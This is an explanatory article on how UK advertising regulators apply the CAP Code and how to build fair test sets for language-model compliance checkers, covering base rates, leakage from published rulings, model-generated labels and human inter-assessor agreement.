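# Can Language Models Apply Advertising Codes the Way Human Regulators Do?

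## How advertising codes are written and how regulators apply them

An advertising code is a set of rules for what advertisers may show, claim and imply. In the United Kingdom, the advertising industry writes the code for ads outside television and radio, and a separate body, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), decides whether ads break it. The ASA publishes its decisions and reasons as rulings. Anyone can now give an ad and the code to a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask whether the ad breaks the code. Judging the model's answer requires some knowledge of how the regulator applies the rules, which a gambling case from September 2026 helps illustrate.

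In July 2026, a paid TikTok post showed a man using a betting app on his phone and telling viewers to "level up your World Cup with Midnite". Mullan (2026) gives the fullest account of the case in *ASA Upholds Complaint Over Midnite Affiliate's TikTok Ad*. Dribble Media, which trades as Midnite, told the ASA that it had not approved the post, which came from an affiliate marketer, Limay Media. Limay Media replied that the man was entirely AI-generated, that it had not used any real person's image, and that it had intended him to be an adult. *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character* (Tupikova, 2026) reports a stronger defence, that the man had no age because he was not real. This version is the more interesting argument, but it is a trade reporter's paraphrase and does not appear in Mullan's account.

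The ASA upheld the complaint on 16 September, agreeing that the ad broke the code. It had "seen no evidence" that the prompt behind the character specified an age of 25 or over. But it relied mainly on the character himself, citing "youthful facial features, smooth skin and a boyish hairstyle" and an excited manner, and concluded that he appeared to be in his late teens or early twenties. *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad* (Evans, 2026) also reports this conclusion.

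Rule 16.3.14, in the *Gambling* section of the CAP Code, the UK code for non-broadcast advertising, bars anyone "who is, or seems to be, under 25 years old" from being "featured gambling or playing a significant role".

The ASA hardly needed the purpose of rule 16.3.14 to reach its verdict. The rule joins two tests with "or", so a figure without a birth date can still fail the one about appearances. A literal reader could object that "no-one" means "no human being", since a neighbouring rule, 16.3.12, on content that appeals strongly to under-18s, covers "a person or character", and the drafters did not repeat that wider phrase in 16.3.14. In an earlier case, the ASA ruled on a Midnite post with an AI-generated parody of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold. *Star players, big stakes*, a note by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that AI generation was no defence there because the rule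 includes characters. The purpose of 16.3.14 could answer the literal objection, because CAP designed the gambling rules to protect children, young people and other vulnerable people, and a fifteen-year-old watching TikTok sees the same young man whether or not he was filmed with a camera. But the ASA read "seems to be" in the ordinary way, and nothing that Mullan quotes suggests that it felt it had to consider the rule's purpose.

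The ASA's reasoning differed in two older cases. Its advice page for advertisers, *Betting and gaming featuring under 25s*, describes a newspaper ad that promised money back if the footballer Luis Suárez scored. Suárez was 24, and being under 25 was enough to break the rule, however old he looked. The ASA relied more on the rule's purpose in a 2023 case, which CMS Law-Now's *The ASA rules that freebetsdotcom Instagram post is socially irresponsible* (2023) summarises. The post featured another 24-year-old footballer, Mason Mount, but the under-25 rule did not strictly apply because the advertised service led people towards gambling services and was not itself gambling. The ASA applied the substance of the rule anyway, through the general rule that advertisers must act responsibly towards consumers and society.

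### Who writes the code and who rules on it

The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes and revises the Code. Its members are trade organisations for advertisers, agencies and media owners. The current edition, the twelfth, came into force in September 2010, and CAP has amended it many times since. Some of its 22 sections are general, such as those on misleading advertising and on harm and offence, and others cover a single sector, such as gambling, alcohol or motoring.

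The ASA, established in 1962, administers the Code and is funded by a levy on advertising spending. Its permanent staff, called the Executive, investigate and make recommendations, and the ASA Council makes the decisions. The Council has twelve members, two-thirds of whom have no background in advertising. The Code does not have the force of law, and the ASA's main sanction is bad publicity. Media owners may also refuse space to an advertiser. In some cases, the ASA can refer advertisers that will not comply to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law in the UK.

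### From complaint to published ruling

Most complaints never produce a ruling. The ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures* describe several ways a complaint can end without one. The version described here took effect on 29 May 2026 (ASA, *Updates to complaint handling procedures*, 2026).

| Outcome | What happens | Who decides | Target, in working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside remit | The Code does not cover the material | Executive | 10 |
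| No additional investigation | No apparent breach, or action would be disproportionate | Executive | 15 |
| The same, after Council decision | As above, but the case warrants the Council's view | Council | 20 |
| Advice Notice | The ASA explains a possible breach and asks for no assurance | Executive | 25 |
| Informal investigation | The advertiser agrees to amend or withdraw the ad; the ASA publishes its name but no ruling | Executive | 35 |
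| Formal investigation | The Council decides and the ASA publishes a ruling | Council | 60 or 115 |

A member of the public, a competitor or the ASA itself can start a case. The ASA calls its own cases "ASA challenges". If an ad seems to break the Code, the Executive considers what harm has occurred or might occur, how the risk of acting compares with the risk of not acting, and what resources would be proportionate. It prefers "persuasion and consensus", so it settles many cases informally. It sends some clear-cut breaches straight to a compliance team. Neither route produces a ruling, so outsiders can't tell much about whether an ad complied from the lack of one.

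In a formal investigation, the advertiser usually has five or seven working days to answer the complaint and provide its evidence. The Executive then drafts a recommendation that summarises the ad, the issues, the relevant rules and each side's arguments, and proposes whether to uphold the complaint in full, in part or not at all. The advertiser and the main complainant can comment on the draft. The Council considers the papers without an oral hearing and may accept the recommendation, reach a different decision or send the case back for more work. In exceptional cases, an industry panel gives the Council a non-binding opinion first.

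The ASA usually publishes the ruling within 14 days of the Council's decision and keeps it on its website for five years. Either side can request an Independent Review within 21 days of the decision letter if there is new evidence that nobody could reasonably have supplied earlier, or a substantial flaw in the ruling or the process. The Independent Reviewer can ask the Council to reconsider a ruling, but the Council makes the final decision.

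### How to read the rule, and how to read the ad

CAP's Code includes one instruction on how to interpret its rules and another on how to interpret ads. Under rule 1.2, marketing communications "must reflect the spirit, not merely the letter ...", and the gambling and alcohol sections each repeat this for their own rules. For ads, CAP says the ASA assesses compliance by an ad's "probable impact when taken as a whole and in context", which depends on the medium, the audience and its likely response, the product, and any other material that consumers receive.

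A person or a model can read either the ad or the rule too literally. Someone who reads the ad too literally will miss a claim that appears only in the images, or will think that small print cancels a misleading headline. Someone who reads the rule too literally will notice the claim but allow it because the rule's wording does not quite cover it. The Midnite verdict depended on considering the face, clothes and manner in the ad together, while the freebetsdotcom verdict depended on reading the rule broadly.

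CAP has written the generous reading into other parts of the Code. The section on electronic cigarettes defines the product, but because new products may fall outside the definition, it allows the ASA to apply the rules to anything "sufficiently similar to warrant the protection". The scope note for gambling now allows the ASA to draw on the gambling rules when it judges ads for products likely to encourage gambling, such as betting tips, which covers the kind of service in the freebetsdotcom case. CAP adds that interpretation of the Code "will reflect its flexibility" and that the Council's interpretation is final. Under the Code, then, the right answer to a disputed case is whatever the Council decides. Critics may still think a ruling is mistaken, and the Independent Review exists because some rulings are mistaken.

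Ireland's regulator, Ad Standards (formerly the ASAI), uses almost the same formula as Britain's. Under its *Scope & Application*, compliance depends on an ad's "probable effect when taken as a whole and in context", with particular attention to the likely audience, the medium, the location and the product. The ASAI's *Code of Standards for Advertising, Promotional and Direct Marketing in Ireland* (2010) likewise applies "in the spirit as well as in the letter".

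The 2020 code of South Africa's Advertising Regulatory Board (ARB) contains both instructions in consecutive clauses and makes probable impact "the primary test". It goes further than the other two on method by allowing the ARB to depart from the literal meaning of an ad's language where the ad as a whole justifies it, consider survey data, and order a consumer reaction test at the advertiser's expense when the overall impression is in doubt. The ARB interprets advertising that is aimed at children or features them more narrowly, because it considers children likely to take an ad more literally than adults do. A model applying the code therefore has to identify when a literal reading is required, even though the ARB is firmly committed to judging ads by their overall impression.

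### Definite rules and open-ended rules

Some rules leave little to interpret. Under rule 18.19, an ad for an alcohol alternative, such as alcohol-free beer, must prominently state the drink's alcohol by volume. Two people who check the same ad against that rule will nearly always agree. Rule 18.1, by contrast, forbids anything likely to lead people towards "styles of drinking that are unwise". It gives encouragement of excessive drinking as an example but doesn't list the unwise styles. An assessor, meaning anyone who judges ads against a code, has to imagine how viewers would take the ad and then decide whether the style of drinking it would lead them towards is unwise. Competent assessors can disagree on both.

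Many rules combine definite facts with judgement. Deciding what counts as "prominent" in rule 18.19 takes judgement, as does deciding whether an ad is for an alcohol alternative at all, which depends on how the audience is likely to understand it. The under-25 rule combines a fact (how old the person is) with an impression (how old the person seems). Some definite rules also depend on facts that aren't in the ad. Rule 18.15, for example, bars alcohol advertising from any medium in which more than 25% of the audience is under 18, so nobody could apply it to a video file without audience figures.

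A checker may therefore do well on definite rules in a test just by finding a number on a label, and may fail on rule 18.15 because nobody gave it the facts it needed.

### When wording and purpose come apart

A librarian puts up a "No phone calls" sign to keep the reading room quiet. A reader can go against the sign's wording, its purpose, both or neither. The same four combinations arise under the gambling rule.

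| What is broken | In the reading room | Under the under-25 gambling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | A reader takes a call and chats | The Midnite ad |
| Neither | A reader works in silence | An ad whose only actor is, and looks, sixty |
| Only the wording | A reader takes a call, listens to a recorded message and never speaks | An ad whose actor is 24 and looks forty |
| Only the purpose | Two readers talk loudly across a table | The freebetsdotcom post |

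A literalist and a purposive reader give the same verdict in the first two rows and differ only in the mixed rows. Experimenters who study rule-following therefore use mixed cases to tell which way someone reads a rule.

The 24-year-old actor who looks 40 falls into the third row because CAP drew the rule more broadly than its main concern requires. The gambling section is meant to protect vulnerable people, especially under-18s, but the rule sets the age limit at 25. CAP gives no reason alongside the rule. Presumably the seven-year margin is there because people misjudge ages, and it spares the ASA from arguing over whether a 19-year-old model could pass for 17.

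On the text of the code, the ASA would uphold a complaint about that actor. The phrase "not merely the letter" in rule 1.2 means that an ad has to satisfy both the wording and the purpose, so an advertiser who has broken the wording cannot plead that no harm resulted. In practice, the Executive considers harm before it commits any resources, and a harmless breach is a natural candidate for an Advice Notice or no action. The regulator's practice could therefore support both a model that calls the ad a breach and one that calls it not worth pursuing. A fair test has to specify beforehand which of these two judgments the model is being asked to make.

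In the last row, an ad breaks "only the purpose" of one particular rule, and it may still break another. The freebetsdotcom post stayed outside the wording of 16.3.14 but still broke the Code, because the Code also contains a broad duty of responsibility that applied to the post. Given duties that broad, along with rule 1.2, an ad that defeats the purpose of a rule will rarely comply with the CAP Code as a whole. But a given reader, human or machine, may still fail to notice that the ad defeats that purpose.

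### What a compliance checker takes in and gives out

A compliance checker is a language model that receives an ad and an advertising code and classifies whether the ad breaks the code. The ad may be text, an image, a video or a transcript. The model may receive the whole code or only a few rules, with or without guidance and past rulings. The simplest checker returns only "breach" or "no breach". A more useful one also returns the relevant rule, an explanation and a confidence level.

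A checker that looks at ads before publication generally has only the ad, whereas the Council also sees the advertiser's reply and evidence. In the Midnite case, the ASA took into account that it had no evidence of an age in the prompt. The checker's role is closer to the earliest stage of the ASA's process than to the last, and the ASA also uses AI at that early stage. Its Active Ad Monitoring system scans for ads that may break the rules, and Mullan reports that a growing share of gambling investigations now begins there, with no complaint from the public. The ASA has also run a trial on alcohol ads.

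Three measures help show how well a checker performs. Suppose it reads 1,000 ads, of which human assessors judge 50 to be breaches. The base rate, the share of ads that are breaches, is 5%. The checker flags 80 ads, including 40 of the 50 breaches. Its precision, the share of flagged ads that the assessors also judge to be breaches, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Its recall, the share of all breaches that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. A checker with low precision wastes reviewers' time and annoys advertisers who did nothing wrong, while one with low recall misses many of the ads that breach the code.

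Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute. A checker that approved all 1,000 ads would be right 95% of the time but would miss every ad that broke the code.

Precision also shifts with the base rate, even when the checker stays exactly the same. The one above wrongly flags 40 of the 950 compliant ads, a false-alarm rate of about 4.2%. The relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

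If half the ads in a set are breaches, the same checker's precision rises from 50% to about 95%, with its recall and false alarm rate unchanged. Readers therefore need to know the mix of ads behind a precision figure. CAP maintains that the vast majority of ads comply with the Code, so a checker used on ordinary advertising will raise many false alarms for each breach it finds. Published rulings are a different mix because several rounds of sifting remove complaints before the Council sees the rest.

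## Building a test set from published rulings

Testing a compliance checker requires ads that people have already judged. The ASA's rulings provide these, along with the complaint, the advertiser's response and the Council's reasoning. But the ASA didn't write its rulings as test questions, and a tester who pastes them into a model unchanged can get a very high score that is weak evidence of the model's ability to apply the code.

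### One item for each issue

A test item is a question with a known answer. For advertising, the question includes the ad (words, images and sound), the medium, the likely audience, the date the ad appeared, the point under challenge and the rules at issue. The answer is the regulator's verdict, which the model being tested doesn't see.

A whole ruling can't be treated as one test item when the ASA Council upholds only part of a complaint, as it did in *Utility Warehouse Ltd*. A mobile provider's website, seen on 5 March 2026, invited customers to "Enjoy unlimited data". A fair use policy set a threshold of 500GB a month, and the site mentioned it only in an expandable section headed "The legal bit". The complainant argued that the plans weren't really unlimited and that the ad didn't make the restriction clear enough. The ASA rejected the first argument and accepted the second, so the ruling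 gives two test items.

| Field | Is "unlimited" misleading? | Is the restriction clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Ad | Both web pages, with the expandable section and its links | The same |
| Medium and audience | The provider's own website; people choosing a SIM-only plan | The same |
| Date seen | 5 March 2026 | The same |
| Rules | 3.1, 3.3 | 3.1, 3.3, 3.9, 3.10 |
| Verdict | No breach | Breach |
| Deciding fact (tester's notes) | The provider had never charged, slowed or suspended anyone for passing 500GB | Readers had to open a section to find the limit |
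| Where that fact is | The advertiser's reply | The ad |

Splitting the ruling by rule wouldn't have been enough, because rules 3.1 and 3.3, on misleading advertising, appear in both columns. The ad complied with them on one point and broke them on the other. A single "breach" label for the whole ad would also mark a checker as correct if it flagged the word "unlimited" itself, an objection the ASA rejected.

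Some rulings also need splitting by ad. The ASA's *Costcutter Supermarkets Group Ltd* covers an Instagram ad from February 2026 offering a chance to win "Cadbury treats", and the web page it linked to, which pictured Creme Eggs and other Cadbury products. Rule 15.19 bars paid online ads for identifiable "less healthy" food. The ASA ruled against the web page but cleared the Instagram ad under an exemption for brand advertising, because the ad depicted no specific product. It considered the linked page when deciding what the Instagram ad was for, but the law required it to ignore that page when applying the exemption. The test item for the Instagram ad therefore has to include the web page, even though a model must disregard the page when applying the exemption.

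A verdict covers only the points the ASA investigated. When a complainant raises more than three, the ASA picks the three it considers most important, though it may add challenges of its own. "Not upheld" therefore means only that a particular challenge failed, and the ad may have other faults. If the tester hides the point under challenge and asks whether the ad breaks the Code, the checker may find a real fault that nobody raised and be marked wrong. It is safer to state the point under challenge whenever the verdict is "not upheld".

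Two items from one ruling also share an ad, an advertiser and often a line of reasoning, so the tester should keep them together when dividing up the set and shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

### Nearly every ruling finds a breach

*Advertising Quarterly* (2025), from the law firm Taylor Wessing, counts 71 ASA rulings published between 17 August and 16 November 2025. The ASA upheld the complaints in full in 94% of them and in part in another 3%. A checker that answered "breach" every time would have agreed with the ASA on 69 of the 71, or about 97%. A better checker that caught nine in ten of the breaches and correctly cleared the other two ads would have scored lower, agreeing on 64 of the 71, or 90%.

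That quarter was unusually one-sided. By comparison, the ASA upheld 82% of its 85 rulings in the previous quarter. The ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* gives figures for the whole year.

| Outcome in 2025 | Cases | Verdict available to a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | 22,220 | None |
| Informal investigation, action taken | 2,728 | None, though the ASA names the advertiser |
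| Informal investigation, no action | 66 | None |
| Formal investigation, upheld in full or in part | 279 | Breach on at least one issue |
| Formal investigation, not upheld | 30 | No breach on the issues raised |
| Formal investigation, withdrawn | 74 | None |

Of the 309 cases that reached a decision, 90% were breaches. A checker that always answers "breach" could therefore reach 90% agreement on a year's rulings without applying the code at all. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for breaches and compliant ads, where this checker would score 100% and 0%. It would also score zero on a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

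These cases came from 40,119 complaints. The ASA published 298 rulings in the year, according to its *Performance against our 2025 objectives*, or about one for every 135 complaints it resolved.

The sifting also affects which breaches end up in the set. For every case that the ASA upheld formally, it settled about ten informally. It tends to settle when an advertiser corrects the ad promptly and there is no pressing need to establish a policy. Rulings therefore probably over-represent uncooperative advertisers and questions on which the ASA wanted a precedent, and leave out many routine mistakes. According to the ASA's *Complaints and investigations*, an advertiser that doesn't reply promptly can automatically be in breach, so some upheld rulings may not depend on the ad's content. A tester should remove any item whose verdict depends only on the advertiser's failure to reply promptly.

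### Finding ads that comply

The ASA estimates that about 80% of complaints raise no issue under the rules. The ads behind those complaints would provide many compliant cases, but the ASA doesn't publish rulings on them, so a tester has to find compliant cases elsewhere.

Not-upheld rulings have the most reliable label, a reasoned decision by the Council, but there are few of them. There were 30 in 2025, of which 27 concerned non-broadcast ads. If other years were similar, the five years of rulings on the ASA's website would include about 135 non-broadcast ones. Split decisions such as Utility Warehouse add some more if each issue is counted separately.

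The ads in not-upheld rulings are also unusual. In 2025, they drew almost four complaints each, compared with 1.4 for ads in upheld cases. Some test the limits of new rules. Bite Back, the food campaign group behind the Costcutter complaint, also challenged a Thorntons ad that showed a milk chocolate egg and the words "OUR ICONIC EGGS". The ASA cleared it because the egg was not identifiable as a specific Thorntons product, Asian Trader reported. Cases like this are a good test of close calls, but they can't show how often a checker would wrongly flag an ordinary ad.

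Monitoring projects come closer to ordinary advertising. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* describes a collection of nearly 6,000 paid alcohol ads shown to UK consumers in early 2025, of which 96% appeared to comply. But language models assessed the ads first, and ASA experts reviewed only those that the system flagged, so most of the "compliant" labels came from a model. A test using these labels would partly measure whether the checker agrees with the ASA's own system, and a breach that both missed would count as a correct answer. Human assessors could estimate how many breaches the ASA's system missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged ads. Many ads in that sample would also be easy to judge, because nothing in them comes close to breaking a rule.

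A tester can also remove the fault from an ad that the ASA ruled against. In the Utility Warehouse case, the ASA told the company to make sure its claims "were directly qualified with the terms of their fair use policy". The tester could put a line about the 500GB threshold beside each use of "unlimited". Both versions would have the same brand, product and tone, so a checker couldn't tell them apart by recognising the sort of ad that usually breaks the rules.

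This method's weakness is that the ASA never ruled on the edited ad, and the edit might leave another fault in place or create a new one. If every repaired ad gains a disclaimer, a checker could also do well by passing any ad that has one. Assessors should judge both versions without knowing which is the original, and some repairs should delete or soften a claim instead of qualifying it.

A test set can combine all three sources if the tester reports the results for each separately. A checker that passes ordinary alcohol ads but flags most of the repaired ones is probably reacting to the topic or the style.

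Benchmark builders have started to include difficult compliant cases. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of images in four areas, including advertising under the CAP Code. The full set has about 24,000 unsafe cases and 10,000 "hard safe" ones. A checker that always found a violation would be right about 71% of the time, which is still high but leaves much more room to tell a good checker from a useless one.

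### Facts that aren't in the ad

A sensible reader who saw only Utility Warehouse's website could conclude that a plan with a "500GB personal usage cap" isn't unlimited. The ASA disagreed because the company had supplied data on the customers who passed the threshold and explained that it had never acted against any of them. A checker given only the ad lacks that evidence, so scoring it against the ruling would either penalise a reasonable objection or reward a guess of "no breach".

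Other split rulings have the same pattern. In *Virgin Media Ltd*, decided under the separate code for broadcast ads, the ASA accepted the claim "Awarded Best Broadband Experience" after looking into the award, which compared providers on nine measures using tests on 5,000 consumers. But it upheld a complaint that consumers couldn't verify the comparison, because the public document behind the claim didn't give the weight of each measure. In the case covered by ISPreview's *ASA Bans EE Broadband Ad After Sky UK and Vodafone Complain* (2026), the ASA accepted EE's evidence that it was the UK's fastest growing broadband provider, but again found fault with how consumers could check the claim.

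In all three telecoms cases, the ASA relied on the advertiser's private evidence for the point it did not uphold, and on what the public could see for the point it upheld. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that dropping every item that needs outside evidence would remove a disproportionate number of compliant cases, which are already scarce.

A better approach is to record where the deciding facts are and to allow a third answer, "needs evidence". That third answer is the right one to the question about "unlimited" when the checker sees only the ad. The tester can then run the item again with the ASA's summary of the advertiser's reply. The checker still has less evidence than the Council had, because the ASA does not publish confidential material.

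Some of the facts missing from a screenshot determine whether a rule applies, rather than whether a claim is true. Rule 15.19 applies only to paid ads. In the Costcutter case, Mondelez, trading as Cadbury, said it had agreed by phone not to pay for the web page. The ASA compared the page with Costcutter's marketing literature for the promotional package, saw that Costcutter had delivered all the usual elements, and concluded that Mondelez had paid for the page at a discount.

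### When the model already has the answer

Rulings are public, and developers train language models on huge amounts of web text. A model may therefore have learned a verdict from the ruling itself, a law firm's digest or a news headline. This is a form of leakage, in which a model gets information about the right answer by a route that wouldn't exist in real use. A model that has memorized the ruling on the Luis Suárez ad could give the correct verdict without being able to apply the under-25 rule to a new footballer.

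A ruling's text can also reveal its outcome. Even after a tester removes the summary of the decision and the section on what the advertiser must do, the description of the ad can do this, because whoever wrote it selected the details that matter to the case. In the Utility Warehouse ruling, the description quotes the small print at length and notes that it sat in an expandable section, which a shopper would have had to find out by clicking.

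The Costcutter descriptions reveal even more. The ASA describes the Instagram ad as "cartoon-style", with coloured "egg shapes", and the web page as having "photographic images of the packaging", followed by a list of named products. These descriptions are accurate, but they so closely match the legal distinction between a brand ad and an ad for a specific product that a checker that reads them hardly has to examine the ads.

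The remedy is to rebuild each item from the original ad. The ASA is the obvious place to ask for it, because complainants have to send in the ad, with a link and a screenshot or saved copy if it was online. Archived web pages and the ad libraries run by large platforms may fill some gaps. If only the ruling's description survives, someone who hasn't seen the verdict can rewrite it in neutral terms, but can't restore what the ASA left out.

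Testers can check for remaining leakage by giving the model everything except the ad (the advertiser's name, the point under challenge and the rule numbers) and asking for a verdict. If the model can still distinguish breaches from compliant cases, something other than the ad is revealing the verdict.

A tester who adjusts a prompt or chooses example rulings for it needs to set some cases aside for the final test. Splitting the cases by date, with older rulings for development and newer ones for the test, is safer than splitting them at random, because the ASA often rules on similar ads at about the same time. In June 2026, for example, it published two rulings on games that hadn't properly disclosed loot boxes, which are random-item purchases (Browne Jacobson, *ASA monthly insights June 2026*, 2026). If one were used as an example in the prompt and the other in the test, the test case would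 be too easy. A split by date keeps most such groups together. It also resembles real use, where past rulings guide decisions on new ads.

The strictest test uses only rulings that the ASA published after the model's training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. The tester also has to switch off web search, or the model could look up the ruling. The ad itself can be older than the cut-off, because the verdict wasn't public until the ruling was published. Taylor Wessing's *A visual guide to ASA rulings* (2025) puts the average gap between an ad's publication and the ruling at 167 days, so requiring the ad to be newer than the cut-off would exclude more than five months of usable cases.

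New rulings arrive steadily but slowly. *ASA monthly insights March 2026* (Mason and Trivedy, 2026) reports 24 for that month, *ASA monthly insights April 2026* (Mason, 2026) reports 30, and Browne Jacobson counted 35 in June. At 30 a month, with one in ten not upheld, a tester would need ten months to collect 30 rulings that fully cleared an ad. By then, developers would probably have released models with later cut-offs. The practical way to fill the gap is to repair newly banned ads, because the model can't have seen the verdicts on the originals either.

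### Which version of the code applied

Recent rulings are also less likely to rest on superseded rules. Rule 15.19 took effect on 5 January 2026, so the Cadbury web page could not have broken it a year earlier. CAP also revised its rules in 2025 to match new consumer law. Each item should therefore include the rules and guidance in force when the ad appeared, for the checker to use. Otherwise the checker may apply the current Code correctly but be marked wrong because the ruling was based on an older version.

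A verdict can go out of date even if the wording of the rule stays the same. Whether a product counts as "less healthy" depends partly on a government scoring system for nutrients. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the government consulted until 17 June 2026 on applying an updated version of that system to the advertising restrictions, which could bring more products under them. An ad that complied because its product scored well enough might then breach the same rule.

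### Labels made by a model

Real rulings are scarce and lopsided, so one alternative is to generate cases with a language model. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), researchers at the US bank Capital One, did this on a large scale in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*. They started with 680 marketing emails and 460 requirements, and used a model to identify which requirements were relevant to which emails. They then had a model rewrite an email to violate one requirement while changing as little as possible. In separate steps, the model explained the violation and confirmed that it was there. To make compliant versions, the model removed each confirmed violation and checked that it was gone.

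They kept only the confirmed cases and balanced the classes, which left 2,162 violations and 2,162 compliant cases for testing. On a balanced set, a checker that always finds a breach is right only half the time. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that Meta released in 2024, caught 92% of the violations but had an accuracy of only 50%, because it flagged nearly everything. If it had flagged ads at the same rate in Taylor Wessing's quarter of 71 rulings, it would have agreed with the ASA about 89% of the time. The 3B version did best, with 67% accuracy. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what a checker could do now.

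The design of the set is sound in several ways, and it could be useful for training a checker or comparing versions of one. But it can't show whether a checker agrees with human regulators, because no regulator or other human assessor supplied the labels. Suppose the labelling model always accepts disclosures in small print. It will label emails with buried disclosures as compliant, and its confirmation step will probably repeat the mistake. A checker that makes the same mistake will then score higher on these emails than one that treats small print as the ASA did in the Utility Warehouse case. The confirmation step also discards cases that the model labels inconsistently, which are likely to include those that people would find hard. Purpura and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of their results depends on how well the synthetic data represents real data.

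The same problem affects a smaller test of financial promotions. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, had the open model gpt-oss:120b write scenarios about cryptoasset ads, each with a target verdict under one of two principles set by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The target served as the correct answer. When the same model judged the scenarios, it matched the target 96% of the time for the principle that promotions be "fair, clear and not misleading", but only 74% for the duty to deliver good outcomes for customers. Without independent human labels, there is no way to tell whether a mismatch is an error of judgement or a scenario that didn't turn out as instructed. If several qualified people labelled even a random sample of the scenarios, Sarkar could estimate how many of the targets were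 wrong.

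## Finding out how far human assessors agree

Qualified people can apply the same rule to the same ad and reach different verdicts, which affects how a tester should score a model. Suppose a checker agrees with the ASA Council on 80% of the test items. If experienced assessors who hadn't seen the rulings would agree with the Council on 98% of them, the checker is doing badly. If they would agree on only 78%, the checker is doing about as well as the assessors, and many of its apparent mistakes may be on cases where competent people also disagree with the Council.

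Testers need to know how far human assessors agree, even though the Code makes the Council's interpretation final. An advertiser who only wants to know whether the ASA will ban an ad can fairly treat any answer that differs from the Council's as wrong. But people may not be able to predict a final decision from the ad and the rules, and a tester can fault a model for missing a verdict only to the extent that competent people would have reached it. Human agreement doesn't set an upper limit on a model's accuracy, though, because a model that has learned from thousands of rulings might predict the Council's decisions better than most trained people do.

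### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of ads on which two assessors give the same verdict. It is misleading when breaches are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement two assessors would reach if each found breaches at their usual rate but ignored the ads. With two possible verdicts, it is the product of their breach rates plus the product of their no-breach rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here are invented results for two assessors, Ann and Ben, who each read 100 ads.

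| | Ben: breach | Ben: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: breach | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ann: no breach | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Ann and Ben agree on 94 of the 100 ads. Each finds breaches in 5% of the ads, so the agreement expected by chance is (0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.95), or 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), which is about 0.37. It is low because they both flagged only two of the eight ads that at least one of them flagged. If they had flagged five ads each with none in common, they would still have agreed on 90 ads, but kappa would have been just below zero.

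The same 94% agreement gives a much higher kappa on a balanced set. If Ann and Ben each found 50 breaches and still disagreed on six ads, kappa would be 0.88. Kappa from a set of ordinary ads therefore isn't comparable with kappa from a set that is half breaches, and testers should publish the four counts along with the statistic.

Kappa in this form handles two assessors who both judge every ad. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of assessors and tolerates gaps, which suits a panel whose members each read only some of the ads:

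α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

When every ad has the same number of assessors and there are two possible verdicts, observed disagreement is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same ad that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone paired all the verdicts at random. With b breach verdicts and c no-breach verdicts out of n in total, it equals 2bc ÷ (n(n − 1)). Ann and Ben gave 200 verdicts, including 10 breaches, so expected disagreement is (2 × 10 × 190) ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.095. Observed disagreement is 0.06, so alpha is again about 0.37.

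Real figures are available from Australia, where a body called the Advertising Standards Board ruled on complaints about ads. The Advertising Standards Bureau's *Community Perceptions 2007-2017* (2017) compares the Board's decisions on 86 ads with the views of the public. The public had no clear majority view on 23 of them. The Bureau's percentages for each section of the code convert into these counts for the other 63:

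| | Public: unacceptable | Public: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Board: breach | 14 | 8 |
| Board: no breach | 11 | 30 |

The Board and the public agreed on 44 of the 63, or 70%, with a kappa of 0.36. Ann and Ben had almost the same kappa, although their raw agreement was 94%. Agreement varied a lot by subject. The Board matched a clear public majority on 10 of 14 ads challenged as exploitative or degrading, but on only one of 10 challenged as discriminatory, mostly because the public was divided on those.

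### What the ASA's own reviews can show

No second panel routinely re-decides the ASA's cases, so the Independent Review is the nearest available check on the ASA's consistency. The ASA's *2025 Independent Reviewer's report* gives two years of figures, combined here for broadcast and non-broadcast ads.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 18 | 16 |
| Ineligible or withdrawn | 8 | 6 |
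| Not referred to the Council | 7 | 7 |
| Referred to the Council | 3 | 3 |
| – Investigation reopened | 3 | 0 |
| – Wording changed | 0 | 1 |
| – Still in progress | 0 | 2 |
| – Decision reversed | 0 | 0 |

Two years without a reversal is weak evidence that twelve other people would have decided the same way, because few people ask for a review. There were 16 requests in 2025, when the ASA decided 309 formal cases, and people can also request a review when the Council declines to investigate. An unhappy advertiser may just change the ad instead.

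The Reviewer also tests only whether a ruling was "irrational or indefensible", not whether they would have decided differently. Rachel Childs, the interim Reviewer in late 2025, describes this as the test a court uses in judicial review. One request concerned a Telegraph poster that asked whether "athletes born as men" should be "muscling in on women's sport". The complainant found it seriously offensive and objected to the Council's decision not to investigate further. Childs concluded that the Council had weighed the offence against freedom of expression and reached a reasonable decision. She said it wasn't her role to replace the members' judgement with her own. A decision to investigate might also have passed the test, since opposite decisions can both be rational.

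When the Reviewer does refer a case, it goes back to the same Council. The ASA rejected a separate appeal panel after an independent audit in 2017, arguing that a similar panel "would simply be substituting one set of views for another". That may be a good reason not to pay for a second panel, but it implies that the second panel might have different views.

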